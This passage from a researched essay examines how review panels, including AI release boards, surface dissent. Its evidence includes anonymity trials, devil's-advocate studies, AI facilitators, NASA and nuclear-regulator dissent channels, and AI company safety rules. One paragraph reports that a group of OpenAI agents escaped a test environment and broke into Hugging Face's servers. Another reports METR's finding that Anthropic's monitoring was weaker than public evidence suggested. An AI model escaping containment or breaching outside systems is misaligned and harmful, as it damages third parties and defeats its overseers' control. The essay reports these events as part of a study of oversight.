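The effect on accountability is harder to judge. People who know that nobody can trace an opinion to them may put less thought into it, and Foschi's experiment gives some reason to think they would also defer more to any remaining status cues. In the UAI trial, reviewers rated their colleagues' effort slightly higher in anonymous discussions (3.37 out of 5, compared with 3.17), a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the meta-reviewers could see who had written what, so the trial didn't test panels where nobody can.

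Anonymous members also get no credit. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) argues that full anonymity removes the social risk of dissent but can make dissenters feel that they are invisible and that their contribution isn't really theirs. A junior member who spots a serious failure might reasonably want colleagues to know who spotted it. Some UAI respondents argued that people write better reviews when their peers might appreciate them. Others thought named discussions help senior reviewers pass on their skills.

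### Partial anonymity

A panel can hide some information about its members and show the rest, as the designs below do. These designs are mostly untested, so their benefits and weaknesses are inferred from the evidence above.

| Design | What it should improve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Only a secretary knows who wrote what | Reduces deference and fear of colleagues while keeping someone able to check sources | Members must trust the secretary |
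| Each member keeps one pseudonym for the whole case | Shows whether three objections come from three people or one | Each new message makes the author easier to recognise |
| Pseudonyms with domain labels | Tells members whom to ask about a subject | On a small panel, the label may identify the person |
| Names appear after the final vote | Reduces deference and gives people credit | Members may still fear what happens afterwards |
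| Anonymous list of concerns, then a named discussion | Gets concerns onto the agenda safely | The author may have to speak up to defend a concern |

Domain labels are the hardest of these to combine with anonymity. A label such as "ran the filter tests" identifies the expert as surely as a name would. Broader labels such as "works on testing" could apply to several people, but they are less useful for finding the person who has a particular fact. Labelling the claim instead of the person may be better. A secretary could mark the junior member's message "first-hand, result attached", and a rumour about the same test "second-hand, not checked". The other members would learn how far to trust each message without learning anyone's rank.

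Several UAI respondents suggested revealing names once the discussion had ended. This should help with deference, since members would already have judged each argument without knowing who made it. It would do much less for members who fear reprisals, since the expert would still learn afterwards who had disagreed. Late disclosure therefore suits a panel whose members trust each other but defer too readily to titles. If junior members fear reprisals, names need to stay hidden from anyone with power over them, including the chair.

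For a small release board, an anonymous list of concerns followed by a named discussion seems the most practical choice. Each member would privately send the secretary their first judgement, with any evidence attached. The secretary would then circulate all the concerns in random order and in members' own words. Someone other than the author would look into each concern, and the secretary would have to make these assignments, or check the chair's, to avoid exposing the author. The junior member would not have to defend the failed test alone, and could still join in by name when it came up. If colleagues guessed who had raised it, the junior member would be no worse off than with a named list.

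A company could test such a design much as the UAI organisers did, by randomly assigning some cases to named discussion and others to anonymous discussion. If it included old cases whose outcomes it knew but the panel didn't, it could also measure which kind of discussion led to the right decision more often.

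## Devil's advocates, genuine dissenters and AI intermediaries

Private first judgements and anonymous lists reveal a concern only if a member has one. If all five members of the release panel honestly favour release, these procedures will produce five favourable opinions. To make sure it hears an objection, a panel can ask a member to argue the other side, seat someone who already disagrees, or have an AI system raise objections.

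### Assigned and genuine dissent

A devil's advocate is a member the group asks to argue against its leading view, whatever that member believes. The role should make dissent safer, because colleagues can hardly blame someone for an objection they requested. But they may not think hard about the objection.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared sincere dissenters with devil's advocates by keeping the arguments the same and changing only the reason for them. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one such experiment, in which each participant decided how much compensation to award in a legal case. The first ballot showed that two other people shared the participant's preference for a low award. A third person either agreed or argued for a high award. Some participants believed that this dissenter was sincere, while others knew that the experimenter had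 asked for a devil's advocate. The dissenter followed the same script in both cases. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers separated the participants' own ideas from paraphrases of other people's.

In an earlier comparison of devil's advocates and genuine dissenters, the advocates mainly led people to reinforce their initial view, but participants didn't know what the advocates really believed. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, therefore also tested advocates whom participants knew to agree or disagree with the argument they had to make. Judged by the number and quality of participants' solutions, genuine dissenters produced better results than all three kinds of advocate. Even advocates who believed their own argument did worse, so the role itself seems to weaken an objection.

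In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth's explanation is that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending. Colleagues on the release panel might politely answer an advocate's point about the filters and move on, because nobody on the panel needs convincing.

Assigned dissent can still be better than none. Researchers who study business planning often compare devil's advocacy, in which some members criticise a plan, with dialectical inquiry, in which they draw up a rival plan from opposite assumptions. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) reports that reviews of this research found that both techniques improve group decisions. However, some of the improvement could come from the structure they add to the discussion.

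In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared the two techniques in 25 groups working on a complicated planning task. Groups that used devil's advocacy based their plans on better assumptions but took longer to finish them. A release panel that wants to examine the assumptions behind a safety summary might therefore prefer devil's advocacy if it has the time.

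An assigned advocate who has read only the summary can question how the company tested the filters, but can't reveal that one test failed in one language. The advocate may be more useful asking questions than making speeches. Asking "Has anyone seen the results for each language?" would make it easier for the junior member to speak up, whether or not the advocate is sincere.

### When everyone disagrees and everyone is wrong

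Genuine disagreement might help a group only because one side is right. Stasser and Titus hoped that disagreement itself would help groups solve a hidden profile, but their groups did no better when the facts members were given split them between two wrong candidates.

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues describe a more encouraging study that Brodbeck and others published in 2002, in which groups of three chose among three options. Groups found the best option 50% of the time when each member initially preferred a different one, 5% of the time when one member disagreed with the other two, and never when all three agreed. But if three people each prefer a different one of three options, one of them must prefer the best, and the higher success rate might be due entirely to that person.

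Schulz-Hardt and colleagues solved this problem by adding a fourth option, so that all three members of a group could disagree and all be wrong. They gave 135 groups of three a hidden profile about four job candidates. One candidate was the best, and the other three were equally attractive.

Groups whose members all preferred the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the best one. Groups that disagreed did significantly better, even when nobody had started with the right answer, and better still when somebody had. It made no detectable difference whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three disagreed with each other. The 5% success rate in the 2002 study, where a lone dissenter achieved very little, is a reason to be cautious about that last result.

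The benefit of dissent came mainly from making discussion more intense and partly from making it less biased. Members who agree from the start can settle on their shared favourite without going through the evidence, whereas those who disagree have to give reasons, which brings out facts that the others haven't seen. A dissenter can also prompt the majority to examine options that neither side had proposed.

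A panel can benefit from this kind of disagreement only if it has more than two options. When the only choices are to release or delay, one side of any disagreement must be right. The release panel could instead choose among releasing the model everywhere, releasing it with stronger filters, withholding it in one language, and delaying it. A member who argued for stronger filters might be wrong about the remedy but would still give the panel a reason to re-examine the test results.

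A company can't order anyone to have real doubts, but it can look for people who have them. If one in ten qualified employees privately doubted that the model was ready, a panel of five picked at random would include at least one doubter 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). If the company first asked 20 of these employees for their private judgement and reserved a seat for a doubter, it could fill that seat 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰).

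Because the panel would have sought out a member with this opinion, it would have to treat that member's vote for delay as weaker evidence than the same vote from a member picked at random. The company should also look for a new doubter each time, because colleagues may come to treat a permanent sceptic much as they would a devil's advocate.

### An AI system that objects

An AI system can object without career risk. Lee and colleagues tested two ways of using one to support a junior member. They randomly divided 96 Korean adults into 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". Each group decided by text chat which employee to promote and which contractor to hire. The seniors' instructions favoured a safe option, while the junior's favoured a bold one. The researchers told juniors that their pay depended on the seniors' evaluation, although everyone received the same amount. A label beside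 each message showed whether it came from a senior, a junior or the AI.

Every group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In the AI discussion, a language model posted a counterargument after every eight messages, usually as a gentle question. In half the groups, the junior could also send the model private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know the junior could do this. The table shows the juniors' average results, with ratings from 1 to 7.

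| Measure | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and relayed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

The counterarguments alone made juniors feel less marginalised and more satisfied, but had no clear effect on how safe they felt. One junior said they no longer felt like the only one who stood out, because the AI disagreed too. Asch's participants found it easier to resist a majority when one other person departed from it, and an AI may provide some of the same relief.

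When the AI relayed their messages, the juniors instead felt less safe and more marginalised than they did with no AI, and they thought they had less influence. There is weaker evidence that they participated somewhat more. They typed about 23% more text but didn't send more messages, and the difference in text was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The interviews suggest that juniors felt worse because the seniors ignored the AI. One senior admitted to ignoring it simply because it was an AI, and another gave its words less weight because it wasn't a person. A junior who had sent a private message through the AI then watched colleagues ignore it and couldn't claim it without giving up anonymity. Juniors had no reason to take it personally when the seniors ignored a counterargument that the AI had generated itself.

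Other explanations are possible. Juniors with the private channel had to follow the discussion, decide what to tell the AI and wait for its next turn, and they reported more time pressure than the seniors did. Some disliked how the AI reworded them. Lee and colleagues didn't count how often the seniors ignored a relayed message, so it is unclear how much each problem contributed. Only 12 juniors used each version of the AI, and their low status lasted just one session.

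According to *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, about 80% of decisions across all conditions matched the seniors' preference, and neither kind of AI support was enough to change that. Three seniors would outvote one junior anyway, so the figure doesn't prove that juniors gave in. Because the tasks had no right answer, the experiment also can't show whether listening to the junior would have improved the decisions.

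To stop groups from ignoring the AI, Lee and colleagues suggest requiring every member to reply briefly to a counterargument before the vote. On the release panel, the AI might ask which risk would increase if the company released the model now, and each member would have to write a one-line reply. They also suggest letting junior members edit and approve the AI's wording before it posts their message. No trial has tested either remedy yet.

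Lee and colleagues also point out that they could have added a second junior person instead of an AI. Without that comparison, a company can't tell whether to buy software or invite another junior colleague.

### Speaking through a proxy

A relay might work better if everyone knows a person is behind its messages. *Can You Say This for Me?* tested a relay called SecondVoice with 16 students in four groups. The students sat in the same room and wore headsets that showed a virtual character, Bob, at the table. To speak through Bob, a student privately chose whether to question, challenge, agree or make a suggestion, picked a topic and selected one of several points that the software proposed. Bob then waited for a pause, raised his hand and made the point aloud. The researchers had told everyone that Bob's points came from group members, whom he would not name.

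Each group used SecondVoice for one task and an anonymous text board for another. Eight of the 16 students reported using Bob to express something they didn't say aloud, compared with three for the board. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.0625). In the software's logs, all 13 of Bob's recorded contributions came from only five students, so the students' reports may overstate how many of them spoke through him.

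Four of the 13 contributions led to related comments within 20 seconds, and three of those grew into longer exchanges among several people. In one group's survival exercise, Bob raised a concern about drinking water, and four people began working out how much they would need. The researchers saw nothing comparable after the six posts on the text board, which some students found easy to overlook.

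These results are promising for uptake, where many minority concerns fail. But the two channels differed in many ways, including speech, a visible character and how messages were written, so we can't tell which difference made people respond. The students were also equals with no power over each other's pay. They reported feeling about as safe with Bob as with the board.

A menu of suggested points may also work better for raising general doubts than for sharing specific facts. One student kept asking for new suggestions but got similar ones. Because the software bases its suggestions on the conversation so far, it might offer the junior member of the release panel several sensible questions about safety but never "One safety test failed in one language". The junior member would need a way to type that in.

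Another student worried that someone else might take credit for a good idea that came from Bob. One way to avoid this is to use the proxy only to raise a subject. A student who did so watched the group take up the point, then joined the discussion directly.

### More facts but no better decisions

An AI system can also try to draw information out of a group without taking a side. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 281 online groups of five were given a hidden profile. Each group had ten minutes to choose which of three fictional cities should host a sporting event. The full set of 30 facts favoured Eldoron, but the facts that each member received favoured Myloria.

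Some groups had no help, and some saw a single reminder to share what they knew. Others had a facilitator, either a sixth participant with no special training or a language model that posted every 90 seconds. Both kinds of facilitator had instructions to hear from everyone and keep track of the pros and cons, and neither had any of the facts.

Groups with the AI facilitator mentioned 2.9 more facts on average than groups with no help, and 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator. The AI seems to have drawn out more facts partly by calling on people. It addressed a particular member in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for human facilitators. Some participants appreciated being called on, while others felt singled out.

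| Result | No help | Reminder | Human facilitator | AI facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every member added at least one new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| The facts mentioned favoured the best city | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| The group chose the best city | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

The AI did not improve the decisions. The differences in the last row could easily be due to chance. A large benefit is unlikely, because the approximate 95% confidence interval for the AI facilitator's effect, compared with no help, runs from 23 percentage points worse to 6 points better.

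The second row shows that in 63% of groups with an AI facilitator, a simple count of the pros and cons members mentioned would have put Eldoron first, but only 23% of groups correctly chose it. Facts about Myloria, which everyone had favoured at the start, were also much more strongly associated with the final choice than facts about Eldoron. This fits the earlier finding that people discount evidence against their first preference even when they can see all of it. However, the analysis of decisions was exploratory, and members may reasonably have thought that some facts mattered more than others.

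The meta-analysis by Lu and colleagues found that groups that mentioned more of their unshared information tended to decide better. Alsobay's experiment is a useful check on that correlation because it used random assignment to increase the number of facts mentioned, and decisions did not improve. The increase was only three facts out of 30, so a procedure that brought out every fact might still help. But a release panel shouldn't judge an AI facilitator by how many facts it brings out. The panel could have the facilitator list the reasons for each option just before the vote and ask every member which ones had changed their mind.

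Alsobay's facilitator and Lee's AI both ran on GPT-4o, now an old model. A newer one might summarise better or interrupt less, but seniors who ignore an AI because it isn't a person may ignore a better one too. Giving the AI the underlying test results would probably help more. It could then find the failed test itself and show the panel the file, which members could check without trusting either the AI or the junior member.

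### Why panels of language models are weak evidence about people

Testing panel designs on groups of language models would be much cheaper than testing them on employees, and some results make this look reasonable. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) gave three hidden-profile tasks to people and to copies of GPT-4.1. The table shows how often the people and the models were right.

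| Participants | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Both did better after talking, but not as well as with all the facts. The same pattern appeared on a larger set of 65 tasks, where groups of models averaged 30.1% across 15 models, compared with 80.7% for single models that had all the facts.

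However, similar scores can have different causes. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* compared 500 human group chats about a logic puzzle with discussions between AI agents under similar rules. In both, discussion usually raised the average member's score, but the group seldom did better than its best member. The AI groups, though, followed majorities more often, brought out less of what only one member had noticed, and settled on an answer earlier. A design that prevents early agreement among AI agents might therefore do little for people, who already take longer to agree.

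The choice of model also matters. Among people who started with the right answer, 20% ended up with a wrong one. In groups made up of a single model, the figure ranged from 12% to 79%, depending on the model. A company could therefore make a panel design look necessary or pointless by choosing which model plays the members.

Expertise cues are an even bigger problem for simulations. In studies of real juries and hospital staff, people with higher status spoke more. In the instructor test described earlier, however, the labelled agent got only 14.5% of the speaking turns, compared with 33% for an equal share among three.

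No human groups received the instructor label on this puzzle, so the experiment can't show exactly how people would have responded. An AI agent labelled as a junior also has no salary, reputation or future with its colleagues to lose, so the simulation can't test a design meant to make dissent safer.

Research on anonymous debate between models has a similar limitation. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, had models answer a question, read their own answer alongside another model's, and answer again. They measured how much more often a model switched to the other answer than kept its own when the two disagreed. In their account, this difference, Δ, has two sources:

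Δ = [(b₂ − b₁) + (w₂ − w₁)] / B

- b₁ and b₂ are the strength of the model's belief in its own answer and in the other model's.
- w₁ and w₂ are the extra weight it gives to an answer because of a label that marks it as its own or as another model's.
- B is the model's total belief across all possible answers after the update.

Removing the labels that show whose answer is whose makes w₁ and w₂ equal, so only the difference in belief remains. On a set of medical questions, one model switched to the other answer in 80% of disagreements and kept its own in 19%, a difference of 61 percentage points. Without labels, the difference was only 2 points, so nearly all of it came from knowing whose answer was whose. Removing the labels also made the model 64% less likely to abandon a right answer for a wrong one, but only 15% less likely to correct a wrong answer.

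Choi and colleagues removed the labels "self" and "peer", not "expert" and "junior", so their finding is weaker support for anonymous discussion than it first appears. The method works because a model can't tell which of two unlabelled answers it wrote, but human reviewers remember their own opinions. A company that has several AI models judge outputs together can apply the finding by deleting the labels. For a panel of people, the UAI trial of anonymous reviewers is a much better guide.

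## Safety review boards: minority reports, escalation and retaliation

A safety review board may discuss a concern properly but not make the final decision. A dissenter on the board often has to persuade someone higher up, who may also control the dissenter's career. Little public evidence shows how this works inside AI companies, but NASA and the US nuclear regulator have dealt with the same problem for decades, and investigators have questioned the people involved.

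### Columbia and the chain of command

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit to check for damage, but managers turned them down. The shuttle broke up on its way home, killing all seven astronauts.

Rodney Rocha, one of the engineers, wrote an email protesting the refusal but never sent it. He told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that he hadn't wanted to jump the chain of command and had deferred to management's judgement. Other engineers thought colleagues and managers might ridicule anyone who raised a contrary view. Rocha later told the story at a NASA forum as *Accident Case Study of Organizational Silence & Communication Breakdown* (2011).

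Managers had in effect asked the engineers to prove that the shuttle was in danger, although NASA's usual rule was to prove that it was safe. The engineers couldn't prove the danger without pictures. A release panel would make the same mistake if it told the junior member to prove that the failed test mattered but wouldn't pay for a second test.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's safety staff, whose job was to provide checks and balances, did not speak up either. In a passage quoted by the Center for Public Integrity, the board concluded that a "silent safety program" and schedule pressure, both present when NASA lost the shuttle Challenger in 1986, had returned by 2003.

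Accident inquiries are better evidence of how a concern gets lost than of how often engineers keep quiet, because inquiries don't cover flights that go well.

### NASA's formal dissent process

The Columbia board recommended an independent engineering authority, paid for by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for schedule or cost. NASA responded by creating "technical authorities" for engineering, safety and health, who report separately from the managers running each project. They also look after a process called Formal Dissent, which Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner (2023), in *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*, describe for staff at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Together with a memo and slides from NASA (2020), their account gives these steps:

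1. Someone who disagrees with a decision asks in writing for the formal process.
2. The two sides write down the facts they agree on, then their own positions, reasons and recommendations.
3. They present the case together to the next level of management. At least two levels above the original decision must hear about it.
4. If the dissenter is still unhappy, they can appeal level by level, as far as the head of NASA.
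5. Each NASA centre keeps a list of its dissents, including their current status and how far each one went.

Goddard forbids retribution and expects technical authorities to seek out people who may disagree before anyone files a dissent. Seeking them out could help someone like Rocha, who had an objection but wouldn't go over a manager's head.

In 2020, a NASA team proposed letting each centre settle its own dissents. The agency's leaders refused because staff would have lost their right to appeal to the top. Instead, they added a faster route for urgent cases. They also dropped the old name, "Dissenting Opinion", because it implied that people could dissent without data.

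Asking dissenters for data keeps out vague objections, but it can also exclude the objection that data is missing. Rocha complained that managers had refused to collect any. An oversight panel could avoid this problem by letting dissenters request a test without first proving there is a danger.

The process also takes time. Hyde and colleagues warn about people who delay decisions by threatening to file, and about others who keep arguing after a decision without ever filing. Neither document reports how many dissents there were or how many succeeded, so it is hard to judge how well the process works.

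### Silence during the Starliner mission

A more recent case suggests that formal rights are not enough. In June 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule took two astronauts to the International Space Station on a test flight. Five thrusters failed as it approached the station, and NASA and Boeing spent the summer arguing about whether the astronauts could safely return in the capsule. NASA eventually brought it back empty.

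NASA published an investigation in February 2026. According to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), its findings about the organisation drew on 66 interviews with people from senior managers to line engineers. Some interviewees felt they had to show the capsule was unsafe, as the Columbia engineers had. Meetings had no published agenda, so people attended every one in case it decided the crew's return.

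According to the NASA investigation quoted in Roberto's *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (2026), staff thought the programme's leaders had made up their minds before hearing everyone, and many stopped speaking up. One interviewee recalled people asking, "Why bother? He's driving in one direction and that's what he wants." Even the technical authorities felt ignored, and others in NASA's governance had to intervene to get more data analysed before the decision. *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (Astronomy, 2026) adds that witnesses described people yelling in meetings and berating safety engineers on muted microphones.

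When reporters asked about rumours of formal dissents during the Starliner mission, officials replied that there was no decision yet to dissent from (*Whither Starliner?*, The Space Review, 2024). This was consistent with the rules, which allow Formal Dissent only after a decision, but much of the silence came before that point. A review board could address this by letting members file dissents against a draft recommendation.

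The cautious side did win, and officials said the final decision was unanimous. The interviewees also knew how the mission had ended, which may have affected their memories. The head of the commercial crew programme told reporters in 2024 that the discussions were tense but not heated, though people in charge of a meeting may be poor judges of how safe it felt to disagree.

Expertise cues contributed to the trouble before launch. *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, a report by NASA's inspector general, found that NASA was at first overconfident in Boeing because of the company's long experience in space, and therefore accepted unrealistic schedules. NASA also didn't use its limited right to see Boeing's simulator training data, so it never fully analysed the failures there. An AI company could make the same mistake with a well-known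 supplier or testing firm.

NASA was also slow to record the problem, taking 21 months to classify the flight as a serious mishap. The inspector general blamed the delay partly on ambiguous rules. Jared Isaacman, the head of NASA when the investigation came out, blamed concern for the programme's reputation. A member of NASA's safety advisory panel thought that an earlier classification would have made it much clearer who had the authority to decide. An AI release panel could agree in advance which test failures trigger an independent review, so that nobody has to argue for one while a release is waiting.

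### The nuclear regulator's channels

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lets staff object both before and after a decision. According to the NRC, people who help write or review a draft document can formally refuse to agree with it, which the agency calls non-concurrence. Staff and contractors can also file a "differing professional opinion" against an established position, and the agency has an open-door policy for taking concerns to managers. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chillin' at the NRC* explains that someone dissatisfied with the reply to a non-concurrence can then file a differing opinion.

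NRC OIG's *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* found that non-concurrence was valuable for discussing differing views and generally worked as intended, but could be improved. Staff have used differing professional opinions less often. *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) estimates that they file fewer than a dozen a year. The low number could mean that staff are afraid to file, rarely disagree strongly, or usually settle matters earlier.

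Lochbaum wrote for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns on nuclear safety, but took the figures from an internal NRC study. In a 2015 staff survey:

- 77% said that it was safe to speak up at the NRC.
- 68% said that they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation.
- 64% said that people could take the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal.
- 20% had heard of someone who got a negative reaction within the past year for raising a differing view.

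A large minority did not feel protected, even at an agency with three separate channels. The last figure doesn't show that retaliation was common, because many people may have heard about the same case. The internal study found that there may have been five reports of reprisal in three years.

The results from people who had filed differing opinions are even harder to interpret. All of these respondents in 2016 reported a negative consequence, but Lochbaum acknowledges there may have been only one. The 2013 survey apparently had nine. Both samples are too small to give a useful estimate of how often filing harms a career.

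The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), which promotes advanced nuclear power, recommends handling differing opinions faster and finding ways to settle them without escalation. Settling disputes early would save time, but a junior dissenter might give in to a manager who just wants the file closed. A neutral person could check that the dissenter really agrees.

### What AI companies' rules provide

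OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendations of the company's advisory group. Under the company's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, any employee can report a suspected breach of the framework through a separate policy on raising concerns.

However, a member who thinks the group followed the rules but misjudged the evidence has no right under the framework to appeal or attach a minority report.

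The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let staff anonymously report breaches of the policy and promised to protect them from retaliation. Reports about the responsible scaling officer, who oversaw the policy, could go to the directors. But like OpenAI's framework, the policy had no procedure for recording dissent from a release decision. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 named internal councils that could approve the company's response to a dangerous capability, but didn't explain how they voted or what happened when members disagreed.

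All three companies have since revised these rules or begun revising them, and a company may record dissent even if it hasn't promised to. OpenAI told Mills in November that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources about the internal debates, and employees at several companies said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. These sources were not a random sample, and we can't tell whether they had tried internal channels first, but there is clearly some dissent that those channels could carry.

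### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* (2026) reported that the dispute involved work with an outside evaluator.

That evaluator was METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and Korbak was its technical contact.

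The three addressed an open letter to the directors' Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, on the grounds that these bodies oversee safety at OpenAI. Korbak and colleagues denied having dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They made these points about their own cases:

- Korbak had tried to follow the company's policies on the METR investigation while it was still working them out.
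- Balesni had kept managers informed about work with other companies, and had removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive email because the IT department hadn't removed her access to an executive's inbox. She reported it within minutes.

OpenAI disputes this version. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found breaches of clear policies on sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave few details. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by advocates for AI whistleblowers, Balesni reports being told of a similar objection, to speaking too much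 to outside safety organisations.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right or how many people at OpenAI became afraid to speak. The letter's claim of a chilling effect is the testimony of three people who didn't survey their former colleagues. They know the company well, but they had just lost their jobs and had a personal interest in the dispute.

The claim is plausible even if OpenAI had good reasons. The NRC considers a chilling effect present when people believe the organisation discourages or punishes dissent, whether or not it does. Staff who can't tell which conduct led to a dismissal may avoid anything that could have led to it, including legitimate conversations with an evaluator. The letter therefore asks OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would be useful whichever account is true, since they also make real breaches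 easier to prove.

OpenAI could measure the effect by having an outside body survey staff anonymously each year, using the NRC's questions. It has no public baseline from before the dismissals, but the surveys could still show whether fear was rising or falling, and whether junior staff were more afraid than senior ones.

### Reviewers who can publish their disagreement

An outside reviewer doesn't depend on the company for promotion and may be able to disagree publicly. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

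The letter had expressed fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR. But in mid-November, OpenAI named METR as one of four embedded assessors, along with Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

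These rules matter most when the disagreement is urgent. If an assessor finds a failed safety test a week before release, with a one-month delay the public would hear about it three weeks after the launch. Redaction could remove the name of the language and leave readers with a vague complaint about testing. A fair rule would require the company to give its directors the assessor's full report before the release decision, however long the public has to wait.

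In an October 2026 review, METR agreed with Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, but not with the main grounds for it. METR thought the risk was low mostly because the models weren't capable enough, and that Anthropic's evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment. After seeing examples withheld from the public, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An internal board that recorded only "low risk" would have left out these reservations.

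Outsiders still depend on insiders to tell them where to look. METR's staff might never ask for the results broken down by language unless the junior member mentioned them. If employees believe they can be fired for talking to METR, METR will learn less, even with generous access.

Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts on its platforms, publishes minority views in its decisions without naming the panel members who prepared them. Each panel has five members from outside Meta, and a majority of the full board must approve its decision. In the board's 2021 decision on Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook, for instance, a minority wanted suspended users to admit wrongdoing before they could return.

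Publishing dissenters' reasons but attributing them only to "a minority" protects dissenters from public attack. Panel members still know who disagreed, so it doesn't reduce deference within the panel. Readers also can't tell whether "a minority" means one person or several, or judge the dissenters' expertise. American drug advisory committees, by contrast, publish each member's vote by name.

Perhaps more importantly, Meta can't remove members for decisions it dislikes. It must also carry out the board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law, although it can reject broader policy recommendations. The board judges posts after the event, usually with no launch waiting, so its procedures might be too slow for decisions about releasing a model. But a company could easily copy the practice of publishing a minority's reasons without naming its members.

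### What a minority report adds

A minority report puts the dissent on record, and can improve the decision if the person in charge reads it in time. The release panel example shows how much information can be lost when a panel gives only its recommendation. We again assume that the expert is right 80% of the time, that the others are each right 65% of the time, and that they all vote independently.

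| Who votes for release | Odds that the model is safe |
|---|---|
| All five members | 48 to 1 |
| The expert and three colleagues | 14 to 1 |
| The expert and two colleagues | 4 to 1 |
| Four colleagues, against the expert | 3 to 1 |
| Three colleagues, against the expert and one other | 0.9 to 1 |

In every row, the minutes could truthfully read "The panel recommends release." A chief executive who required odds of at least 10 to 1 that the model is safe should release it only in the first two rows. In the last row, the model is slightly more likely to be unsafe than safe.

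The reasons for dissent matter as much as the number of dissenters. If the junior member is the only dissenter, the odds are 14 to 1 in favour of release, but the failed test might still weigh against it. A useful minority report would state the fact behind the dissent, attach the evidence and explain what would change the dissenter's mind. It should reach the decision-maker unedited, along with the majority's reply.

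A minority report won't include a concern that a member has already abandoned out of deference. Writing one may also mark the member as a troublemaker, and some would sign the majority's text to avoid that. A board could reduce this pressure by asking every member, including those who voted with the majority, to write down their strongest remaining doubt. This would take each person a few minutes, but a busy executive might start to skim if every decision came with five doubts.

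### What a right of appeal adds

A minority report leaves the decision with the same person, whereas an appeal brings in someone new. Suppose a case can go through three levels of management, and the manager at each level accepts a well-founded objection 30% of the time and a mistaken one 10% of the time. If the managers judge independently and the dissenter appeals every rejection, a well-founded objection succeeds 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³) and a mistaken one 27% (1 − 0.9³). Appeals therefore also delay more safe models.

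These invented figures assume that dissenters are unusually persistent. If half of them give up after each refusal, a well-founded objection succeeds only 44% of the time and a mistaken one 17%. Senior managers may also trust the managers below them, which makes their judgements less independent. NASA's requirement to inform two levels of management at once helps because the second level hears about the dissent even if the dissenter doesn't appeal.

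The person who hears the appeal also needs some independence from the launch. If OpenAI's advisory group appealed to the chief executive, it would be appealing to the person who appoints it. The directors' safety committee would be a better choice if it had staff who could examine the evidence. At NASA, technical authorities do that examination, but the agency's safety advisory panel listed technical authority among NASA's biggest challenges in its 2025 report.

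### What legal protection adds

When a company promises not to retaliate, its own managers usually decide whether it has kept the promise. The law gives dissenters recourse outside the company. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain safety employees for reporting dangers. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and regularly inform their directors about reports.

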